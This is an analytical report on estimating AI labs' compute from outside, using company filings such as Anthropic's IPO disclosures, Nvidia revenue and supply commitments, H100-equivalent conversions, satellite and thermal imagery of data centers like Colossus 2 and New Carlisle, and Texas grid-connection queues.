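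Short-term leases are harder to see in company accounts because American accounting rules let companies keep leases of a year or less off the balance sheet and record only the rent. In June 2026, Alphabet signed a short-term lease with a commitment of about $5.8 billion, to begin in the third quarter. The filing does not specify what Alphabet is leasing. If it is computing capacity, Alphabet is adding the equivalent of 11% of a quarter's capex, and none of it will be recorded as capex.

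Capex can also rise without an increase in capacity, because it measures dollars. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, rose from 52% of the chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% in the most recent estimate. If memory per chip and the cost of everything else had stayed the same, this shift would mean that memory had become 57% more expensive and that component costs per chip had risen 30%. Newer chips also carry more memory, so part of the increase paid for additional memory.

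Dividing growth in spending by growth in prices gives an estimate of growth in volume. If comparable equipment cost 20% more than a year earlier, the four companies' 84% increase in spending would have bought only about 53% more of it. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center needs $38 billion of up-front capex. At that price, $210 billion would pay for about 5.5 gigawatts if the companies spent all of it on such sites, which they did not. If prices were 20% higher, it would pay for 4.6. But a new generation of chips usually does more calculation per dollar, so computing capacity can grow even when spending is flat.

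### Anthropic's compute bill

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in capex figures because they rent compute, which is an operating expense, and the supplier records any capex. Before Anthropic published its own accounts, outsiders had to piece together its compute costs from other companies' filings. For example, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found that Amazon's quarterly report described a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of compute.

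Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering, made public on October 26, 2026, shows its compute spending more directly. Compute was the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). Compute and infrastructure together came to $8.945 billion in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments*, 2026). Subtracting the second-quarter figure from that total gives about $3.3 billion for the first quarter. The revenue figures for the first and third quarters come from similar subtractions.

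| Quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| First | about $3.3 billion | about $4.7 billion |
| Second | $5.6 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third | nearly $10 billion | about $17 billion |

This spending by Anthropic usually grows fourfold a year, or doubles every two quarters. Between the first and third quarters of 2026 it almost tripled, which is clearly faster than the trend. Revenue grew even faster over the same period, by a factor of about 3.6, so ordinary commercial growth is an obvious explanation.

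The third quarter alone is harder to dismiss, because compute spending rose by roughly 75% and revenue by only 46%. Much of the difference probably comes from one supplier. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with reduced fees in May and June 2026. The full fee is $3.75 billion a quarter, compared with a total increase in Anthropic's compute spending of a little over $4 billion. But the contract identifies only the source of the capacity, which Anthropic could have used for customers, research or both.

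The half-year total of $8.945 billion conflicts with another report. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $9.7 billion for research and development computing alone in the same six months. Either the two reports use different categories or one of them is wrong. The $8.945 billion total fits better with the quarterly figures.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

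Reports on the filing also differ on the size of Anthropic's commitments. Kahn counts at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and as much as $750 billion with leased chips, while Forlini gives $542–567 billion for future compute and infrastructure. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), an amendment of November 10 listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. The comparable total in an earlier filing was $895.4 billion, so the increase was 0.6%. Comparing the new total with Kahn's upper figure would wrongly suggest a 20% increase in about two weeks.

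The contracts also differ in how firmly they bind the company. According to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, Anthropic must make minimum payments to three cloud companies even if it doesn't use the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. Microsoft's minimum is $44.9 billion, Amazon's is $110.0 billion and Google's is $121.3 billion. The SpaceX agreements of May 2026 would be worth about $45 billion over three years at the full fee, but either side could end them on 90 days' notice, so only about $3.75 billion would be certain at any time. Anthropic and SpaceX signed further deals through October, and Forlini puts the total at up to $120.5 billion through 2029.

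Adding these sums to the suppliers' own commitments could count the same machines twice. Anthropic's commitment to Google is an obligation for Anthropic and future revenue for Alphabet, and Alphabet may have its own purchase commitments for the chips that will serve the contract.

The schedule is the most useful part of the disclosure for detecting a change at the lab. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. If its compute spending kept quadrupling each year from the third-quarter level, it would spend about $102 billion over those 12 months. The existing contracts cover about 70% of that, so they are not evidence that Anthropic has committed to growth above its trend, although it can still sign more.

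Commitments also reflect what a lab thinks it can afford. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its expectations, so that it can still pay if demand is weaker than expected. A lab that plans this way might hold off on signing contracts even if its researchers badly wanted more compute, and might sign many more after a quarter of strong sales.

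Anthropic's accounts may soon become harder to compare with earlier ones. Around the end of September 2026, it began signing leases for Anthropic Direct, a program in which partners provide and manage data centers for it. Forlini reports $125.2 billion of rent over five-year leases, excluding interest. If these count as finance leases, Anthropic will record the equipment on its balance sheet and the cost as depreciation and interest. An analyst who tracked only Anthropic's payments to cloud providers could then see those payments grow more slowly while the lab's capacity kept rising.

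## Chip orders, shipments and rental prices

Even if a lab changes how it contracts for compute, someone still has to buy the chips. Nearly all of these chips pass through a short supply chain whose companies publish their own figures, some monthly. Outsiders can use these figures to check what buyers report and to estimate how much computing capacity the money bought.

### What each stage publishes

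Companies such as Nvidia, Google and AMD design AI chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) usually makes the processor, or logic die, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC and a few other firms then join the processor and memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the finished chips into servers for data centers.

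| Stage | Main companies | Public figures | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD, Amazon | Revenue, supply commitments, a few shipment totals | Quarterly |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Total revenue; revenue by market | Monthly; quarterly |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Revenue; South Korea's chip exports | Quarterly; monthly |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC | Remarks about capacity, analysts' estimates | Irregular |
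| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Total revenue | Monthly |
| Delivery | Cloud companies | Customs records; capex | Monthly; quarterly |

TSMC reports each month's revenue about ten days after the month ends, much sooner than quarterly accounts appear. But the figures cover everything the company makes, including phone processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic production in 2025. At that share, a 50% jump in their chip production would raise the total by about 6%, and strong phone sales could do the same. The same four companies used over 90% of the world's HBM and of its capacity for CoWoS, the main kind of advanced packaging. Monthly figures for packaging alone would therefore be far more useful, but TSMC doesn't publish them.

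Customs records show which country chips went to, but not which lab will use them. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

### Nvidia's latest quarter

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Its Data Center business brought in $107.6 billion of this, 110% more than a year earlier. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the filing, divides Data Center sales into $60.1 billion from hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion from specialist AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Sales to the second group grew 195% in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers grew about 71%. Tracking only hyperscalers' capex would therefore miss the faster-growing part of the market.

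Neither group corresponds to a lab, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent from both kinds of company. Nvidia also doesn't separate training sales from inference sales, as Blackwood (2026) points out in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. It didn't give a shipment count or an average price for Vera Rubin, its newest system.

An extra week in a quarter can distort even these large totals. Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter, a 12% increase. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so average weekly revenue would rise by only about 4%.

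Sales can also beat a forecast without any change in demand. In August, Nvidia forecast sales of $108 billion for the October quarter, give or take 2%, and it sold 7% more than the midpoint. If customers were already waiting for chips, Nvidia may have sold more because it obtained components sooner than it expected.

### From revenue to H100-equivalents

Chipmakers seldom disclose how many chips they sell. For Nvidia and AMD, Epoch AI starts from reported revenue, allocates it among the chip models on sale and divides by estimated prices:

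chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price

H100e = chips sold × (speed of the model ÷ speed of an H100)

Speed here means the peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision kind that AI models can use. Epoch AI then compares its Nvidia totals with the few shipment figures the company has disclosed.

The method gives a rough estimate for Nvidia's latest quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin accounted for $20 billion of sales. If the remaining $87.6 billion of Data Center revenue came from Blackwell, the previous generation, and 15% of it paid for networking and other equipment, about $74.5 billion was for chips. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, Nvidia sold about 1.86 million Blackwell chips.

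We can convert these chips to H100e by comparing their speed with an H100's. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* lists a rack of 72 GB200s, a common Blackwell model, at 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, or 10 quadrillion per chip. Each chip can do about half as many 8-bit operations, or about 5 quadrillion a second, and an H100 can do about 2 quadrillion, so a Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100e. The quarter's Blackwell sales come to about 4.7 million H100e.

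The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. It would be 5.3 million H100e at $35,000 per chip and 4.1 million at $45,000. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e. If shipments then grew at the general trend of 2.5-fold a year, they would reach about 5.9 million three quarters later. Vera Rubin would have to make up the difference, which is 0.6 million H100e at the lowest price, 1.2 million at the middle price and 1.8 million at the highest. An error of one eighth in the price could therefore make shipments look about 10% off trend when they are on it, or hide a real departure of that size.

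Epoch AI's own estimates have similar error ranges. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a 90% interval from 15% below to 17% above the central figure for Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the fourth quarter of 2024. For Google's TPU v6e in the same quarter, the interval is from 32% below to 39% above. Epoch AI warns against taking its intervals for Huawei too literally, because it has no revenue model for that company.

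Amazon's chips are the hardest to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses Amazon's large data centers to set a minimum number of Trainium chips, but its central estimates rest on indirect evidence. The dataset lists 125,000 Trainium2 chips in each of the first three quarters of 2024. Such figures may be good enough for an annual total, but they can't show whether deliveries sped up from one quarter to the next.

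Even a perfect count in H100e would leave out much of what determines how many agents a chip can run. A GB300 rack has about 54% more memory than a GB200 rack and does 50% more 4-bit operations, but its 8-bit speed is about the same, so its H100e hardly changes. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li compared chips on the kind of inference that agents need, taking memory and communication between chips into account. By this measure, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer hardware could let a lab run many more research agents than one would expect from its growth in H100e.

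### The world stock

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis, reports that the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

The trends give a rough estimate of the stock since then. The designers that Voronoi lists shipped about 4.5 million H100e in the fourth quarter of 2025. If quarterly shipments then grew at the usual 26%, the designers shipped another 22 million by the end of September 2026, for a total of about 39 million. Extending the growth of the stock itself gives 42 million, with a range of 36 to 49 million across the interval.

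These totals are too coarse to show what one lab is doing. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, a tenth of the world stock. If it had obtained 30% more than expected, the world total would have been only 3% higher, or less if other buyers had received fewer chips as a result.

### When supply is the limit

Shipments are a poor measure of demand when manufacturers sell everything they can make. Suppose factories can produce 100 chips a quarter and buyers order 130, leaving a backlog of 30. If a lab whose research is accelerating orders another 30, shipments stay at 100 and the backlog grows to 60. The lab might get its chips early by paying more, but another buyer would then wait longer and total shipments would stay the same.

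In this extreme case, the likelihood ratio would be 1, so an outsider would learn nothing from shipments. In reality, manufacturers can increase production a little, and high demand leads them to build more plants. But plants take years to build, so a rise in shipments may reflect a decision made years earlier.

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than logic dies, limited AI chip production in 2025. Its *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of each component chip designers used by working backward from chip sales. It adjusts for manufacturing delays and changes in inventory, then converts the chips into wafers, packages and memory. Inventory adds uncertainty because, as Epoch AI notes, Nvidia and AMD report it in dollars rather than chips.

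This analysis can show which component is scarce, but not how many orders are unfilled. It is based on chips that customers have received, so a lab's unfilled order for 100,000 chips would not change the result.

Nvidia's own orders from its suppliers are a better indicator of the demand it expects. Its supply commitments rose 40% in the October quarter, from $279 billion to $390 billion. Its cost of sales that quarter was about $29 billion, so the commitments would cover more than 13 quarters at that rate, up from fewer than 12 a quarter earlier. Nvidia must expect to sell much more, to hold some of these contracts for years, or both.

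Commitments can also rise because Nvidia fears shortages. In August, its memory commitments alone stood at $160 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. A company that expects memory to stay scarce has reason to reserve several years' supply even if its forecast of chip demand hasn't changed. The dollar total also rises when memory becomes more expensive. Commitments are more sensitive to demand than shipments are, but they depend on Nvidia's expectations about the whole market, of which one lab's research needs are only a small part.

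### What prices add

Extra demand for chips can raise rental prices even when shipments can't increase. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, and data firms compile daily indexes of what they charge. Suppose a lab that uses 5% of all rentable chips wants to double its share while the supply is fixed. Other renters must then cut their use by about 5%. If renters cut their use by 5% when the price rises by 10%, the lab's extra demand will raise the price by roughly 10%. An outsider could see the increase in these indexes within days, long before a new factory could add to shipments.

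But a 5% increase in customers' chatbot use would have the same effect on the price. Rental prices also depend on the age of the chips, because a new generation makes the old one less attractive, and on software that gets more work out of each chip. Many large buyers own their chips or rent them under multi-year contracts, so they can move chips from serving customers to research without affecting the hourly rental market.

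The price of using an AI model is an even less direct measure of scarcity. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expected the compute shortage to raise the price of access to frontier capabilities and push everyday users toward smaller models. But in October 2026, it reported that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. Both can be true. If renting a chip costs 20% more but better software lets it produce 50% more text, the cost per word falls by 20% even though the chip is harder to get.

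Memory prices are an indicator from further up the supply chain. Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of sales, to fall from 74.8% in the October quarter to 71–72% in the next, which would raise its costs per dollar of revenue by 11–15%. Expensive memory probably explains part of this, but early production of a new system like Vera Rubin can also be costly. Samsung expects the shortage of DRAM, the type of memory used to build HBM, to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory*.

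Phones, personal computers and ordinary servers need DRAM too, so its price can rise without any increase in orders for AI chips. Agents add to this demand because they run programs on general-purpose processors (CPUs), which need their own memory. Wccftech reports that data centers used to have eight AI chips for every CPU and now have four, and it expects the numbers to become nearly equal. A lab that automated its research would need more CPUs and memory, but so would a company that sold coding agents.

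### How many agents the chips could run

Whether automated research requires new chip orders depends partly on how many agents the existing orders will support. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents could run at once. Epoch AI projected how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) manufacturers would ship from 2025 through 2027, because HBM limits chip production. It then calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips could be made with that memory and multiplied the result by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

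The chips could run between 33 and 171 million agents at the same time on today's most capable models. Since an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, this would match the working hours of about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. The estimate applies once the chips are running, and delays in building data centers could push that beyond 2027. It also counts working hours, which are weak evidence of whether an agent can do a researcher's job.

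Running 100,000 research agents at once would use 0.3% of this hardware at the low end of Epoch AI's range and 0.06% at the high end. A lab with 5% of the hardware could run them on about 6% of its own share, even at the low end. It could move those chips from other work instead of ordering more.

There might even be more chips than paying customers need. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the hardware served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If demand falls short, labs could run research agents on the idle chips, and research could speed up while chip orders and rental prices fall.

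Experiments could use far more compute than the agents that design them. If each of the 100,000 agents used one Blackwell chip full-time for experiments, the lab would need 100,000 chips, about 5% of Nvidia's Blackwell sales in the example above. A million such agents would need a million chips, or about 2.5 million H100e, which is more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. A lab of that size would have to order more chips or find ways to learn from smaller experiments.

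## Data-center construction and electricity supply

Epoch AI uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the computing capacity of individual data centers. Some of these sites serve a single lab, so outsiders can learn more about that lab from these estimates than from global chip sales.

### From an image to a chip count

The estimates described in Epoch AI's *Methodology* start with finding the data center. Analysts follow company announcements, news, social media and other databases. They sometimes find one site while studying another, as when a search for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio also led them to Amazon and Microsoft sites. Free, low-resolution images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show cleared land and new buildings. The analysts buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less to see details such as the number of fans on a cooling unit.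 Cooling units, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Many sites are still missing, and those below 100 megawatts (MW) are easier to overlook than large ones. Adding existing sites to the database can also be mistaken for new construction. At the end of November, the combined capacity of the listed sites rose from 15.1 to 15.7 gigawatts within days, partly because Epoch AI had added three sites.

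Data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, which lists the generators' number and size. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest AI sites it is increasingly much lower. Permits also describe plans, which can be delayed. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that total power would pass one gigawatt in January 2026 at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, in February at Colossus 2 in Memphis and in July at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Judging by Epoch AI's later entries, New Carlisle passed that mark in about March, Colossus 2 between April and June, and Abilene around the start of November.

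The cooling equipment gives a better idea of what a site can run now. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site needs cooling roughly in proportion to its IT power, the electrical power available to the computers themselves. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a unit's capacity to its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates:

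IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies.

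One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. According to a permit, the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

Product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in Epoch AI's estimates of data-center power from cooling equipment. Its model's predictions fell between 77% and 118% of the other figures available for comparison, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same figures, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which means a range of about 710 to 1,400 MW for an estimate of 1,000 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers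 and estimated 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size.

If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it can skip the cooling model and multiply the number of chips by the power each one's server needs, adding 14% for other IT equipment. This is the more reliable method. Usually, however, it has to work in the opposite direction:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other IT equipment)

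To do this, Epoch AI needs to know the type of chip. If nobody has disclosed the type, Epoch AI assumes that the owner installed the chips it had acquired about one quarter earlier.

Epoch AI gives no general error range for this step, but its revisions show how large an error can be. *AI data centers updates* reports that on November 6, 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing capacity of Huawei's data center in Wuhu by 45%, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents, solely because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

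Epoch AI estimates the cost of every site by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, so the cost estimate adds no information beyond the power estimate. About $26 billion of this pays for servers and networks, and the rest pays for the building, land and utilities. Epoch AI's 2025 figure of $44 billion was per gigawatt of server power, which excludes the 14% that other IT equipment adds. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, so almost all of the apparent fall in cost comes from the change of definition.

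### New Carlisle and Colossus 2

Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses them. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's company xAI began building in 2025. Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 at the end of November 2026.

| | New Carlisle | Colossus 2, earlier listing | Colossus 2, latest listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 1,037 MW | 946 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Computing capacity | 818,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 1,475,000 H100e |
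| H100e per megawatt | 789 | 1,175 | 1,184 |
| Cost at $38 billion per gigawatt | $39 billion | $36 billion | $47 billion |

In the earlier listing, Colossus 2 had more computing capacity than New Carlisle despite having less power. Colossus 2 now leads on both measures and still gets about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt. Most of New Carlisle's chips are Amazon's Trainium2, while Colossus 2 uses newer Nvidia chips that do more calculation per watt.

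Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on filings, chip data and images of the buildings, because Amazon cools them without large external units that Epoch AI could count. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings that Epoch AI already considered operational. Epoch AI estimates that these buildings have 398 MW of IT power, or about 57 MW each, and its figures for the next nine buildings work out to the same amount per building.

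The dates are less certain. Epoch AI dated its latest increase, of 127 MW on October 19, 2026, using a rule of thumb that a building starts operating five months after its roof is finished, then added four months because other equipment was incomplete. The most recent satellite image was from June 3, so the October entry would be the same even if Amazon had rushed to open the two buildings in August.

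In Epoch AI's figures, these two buildings also have about 1,040 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 750 in the older ones. The higher ratio is close to that of the buildings planned for 2028, where Epoch AI assumes Amazon will install Trainium3, so Epoch AI has apparently assumed newer chips in the two latest buildings too.

The evidence for Colossus 2 is stronger. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers there, enough for about 200 MW. SpaceX's filing for its share offering later described a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips using 210 MW of server power. Adding the usual 14% to convert server power to total IT power gives 239 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also matches two later expansions in the filing to new equipment at the site. By June 2026, the disclosed chips implied 946 MW, while the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW and the gas turbines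 about 900 MW. It is reassuring that the three kinds of evidence agree within about 10%, though the chip and power figures come from the company.

A lab could gain much more computing capacity by installing more efficient chips, without changing its site's power supply. If Amazon filled New Carlisle with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 1.23 million H100e on the same 1,037 MW, about 50% more than it has now. Satellite images might not show the change.

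Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity may not show how much of it one lab has. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2, but doesn't know how much of it each one uses. The extra 300 MW in the latest listing could serve any of them.

### Announcements and the ground

Satellite images are also useful for checking what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the company Khazna's announcements about a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with Google Earth and Sentinel-2 images from May 2024 to November 2025. Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each at the site.

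Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth, so the announcement was accurate. On April 21, 2025, the company said that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that the foundations were unfinished, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its schedule also slipped from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to a date, given in April 2025, of December 2026 for an initial phase.

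The second case study covers the original Colossus site in Memphis, now called Colossus 1. The Federation of American Scientists used an Airbus image from October 2025 to identify the data hall, cooling equipment, gas turbines and three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of the substations. The third was about the same size as one of these, which had a capacity of 150 MW, so the Federation estimated 150 MW for the third as well. This estimate matched an additional 150 MW that xAI had requested from the utility.

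The study also reports that Epoch AI's cooling method gives 200–500 MW for the site, consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW. This is a weak test, because the range is wide and 300 MW is only the grid supply. A better check is *Colossus 1 & 2* by Cleanview, a company that tracks data-center power projects, which lists 300 MW of grid power and about 198 MW of gas turbines at the site, or roughly 500 MW in all. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the IT power at 340 MW, and multiplying by Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 gives 476 MW, close to Cleanview's total.

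The largest mismatch at Colossus 1 was in the number of turbines. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35, while xAI had sought permits for 15. An analyst who relied on the permit applications would have badly underestimated the site's power supply that spring. By October, after the site had gained more grid power, the satellite image showed 12 turbines.

On January 17, 2026, Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational and was the world's first gigawatt training cluster, in a post that Earthjustice's *60-Day Notice of Intent to Sue* quotes. Four days earlier, Epoch AI had estimated its IT power at only 239 MW. The power supply also contradicts the claim. The site had no grid power, and its 27 turbines could produce nearly 500 MW, according to the Senate EPW Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*.

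### What heat can reveal

An ordinary satellite image shows that a building exists, but not necessarily that it is in use. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged that a building at Huawei's Horinger site was operating, partly because its *Satellite explorer* showed coloured streaks on some of the building's cooling fans. A satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, so a moving blade leaves coloured traces. However, the Federation of American Scientists points out that ordinary images don't reveal how fast the fans are turning.

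Thermal cameras can provide more direct evidence. In April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the Memphis turbines, commissioned a flight over Colossus 1 that captured images of 33 of the 35 turbines emitting heat, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*. Willison (2025) noted that the mayor of Memphis had claimed only 15 were in active use. Thermal drone footage from January 2026, reported in Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*, showed that turbines were also running at the power plant for Colossus 2, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

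Satellites can now do something similar without anyone going near the site. In December 2025, the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a large Bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* (2025) reports SatVu's statement that heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards made clear which parts were active and which were dormant. This interpretation is SatVu's own, and the company sells such images. Its HotSat-2 satellite has been taking new images since 2026. UP42's marketplace page *SatVu* offers them for sale and shows a data center in Abilene as an example.

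Coarser images are much less informative. HAQAST (2025), a team that applies satellite data to health and air quality, used a free Landsat image to show that a data center in Atlanta was warmer than the buildings around it. But a roof can be warm because of its material. *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres* (Harper, 2026) describes a study of 12 sites near Tokyo over 13 years. The study found that opening a data center cooled the local ground surface by 1.8–2.2 °C during the day, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. Waste heat from the servers caused very little warming at night. An outsider therefore needs to see individual chillers and transformers, and even a warm chiller shows only that the computers are running.

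### Who sees the electricity

Electricity leaves several kinds of record, and each measures something different.

| Record | What it measures | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Power-purchase contract | Electricity a buyer has agreed to pay for | Buyer and seller; the public if they announce it |
| Grid-connection request | Power a developer may want | Utility and grid operator; the public mostly sees totals |
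| On-site generators | Power a site could produce itself | Regulators, through permits; anyone with suitable images |
| Meter readings | Electricity the site actually uses | Customer, utility and grid operator |

A power-purchase contract is usually a long-term agreement to buy the output of a particular power plant. A buyer that signs one expects to need electricity, but the plant may be far from its data centers, and the buyer may be using the contract to meet a climate target. The plant's stated capacity can also be much higher than its average output, since a one-gigawatt solar farm might average only a quarter of a gigawatt over the year. Alphabet's decades-long energy contracts, for example, are weak evidence of how much compute it will have next year.

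On-site generators can give earlier warning, because a company needs permission for most of them. In May 2025, before xAI had applied for an air permit at a second Memphis site, SELC obtained records in which xAI's consultants described their pollution modeling for turbines there (SELC, 2025).

The number of turbines at xAI's Southaven plant was hard to establish. Campaigners believed there were 33 when they sued over the plant in April 2026. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. None of these were the 41 permanent generators that the state had permitted in March, which xAI had not installed. The permitted generators and the turbines on site each had a total capacity of more than a gigawatt.

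On-site power also lets a company skip the queue for a grid connection. In Texas, sites with no grid connection generally fall outside the grid operator's process for new customers, so its figures might not include them.

### The queue in Texas

Requests for grid connections are a poor early indicator, even though developers usually make them before they build. Figures for the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, show why. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) reported about 226 gigawatts of requests from large users in December 2025, 72.9% of it from data centers. By mid-2026, the total had passed 438 gigawatts and the data-center share was nearly 90%, according to ERCOT's *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (2026). Data-center requests had grown from about 165 to nearly 395 gigawatts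 in roughly six months.

The 99 data-center sites in Epoch AI's database have a combined power capacity of about 20 gigawatts, including cooling. Data centers in Texas alone had requested about 19 times as much, although the Texas grid has never supplied more than 85.5 gigawatts at once.

To join ERCOT's queue, companies only had to fill out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that ERCOT's Jeff Billo told its board some requests might be speculative, and that ERCOT often knew little more than their size, timing and rough location. Industry experts suspect that large companies file many requests and wait to see which succeeds first, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*.

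Duplicate applications can make the queue grow even when no company's plans change. Suppose ten companies each want one gigawatt and each apply at three possible sites, so the queue holds 30 gigawatts. If delays get worse and each company applies at six sites to improve its chances, the queue doubles to 60 gigawatts, but the companies still intend to build only ten.

Approvals and actual use were far smaller. LLI Radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, a site that compiles ERCOT's documents, gives these figures from a March 2026 report:

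| Stage | Power | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | about 410 gigawatts | 100% |
| Approved to energize | 9.0 gigawatts | 2.2% |
| Observed operating | 3.9 gigawatts | 0.9% |

Many of the other requests are for later years, so the table does not mean that developers will abandon 98% of them. Still, a change of one percentage point in the share of requests that are speculative would be larger than all the capacity then operating.

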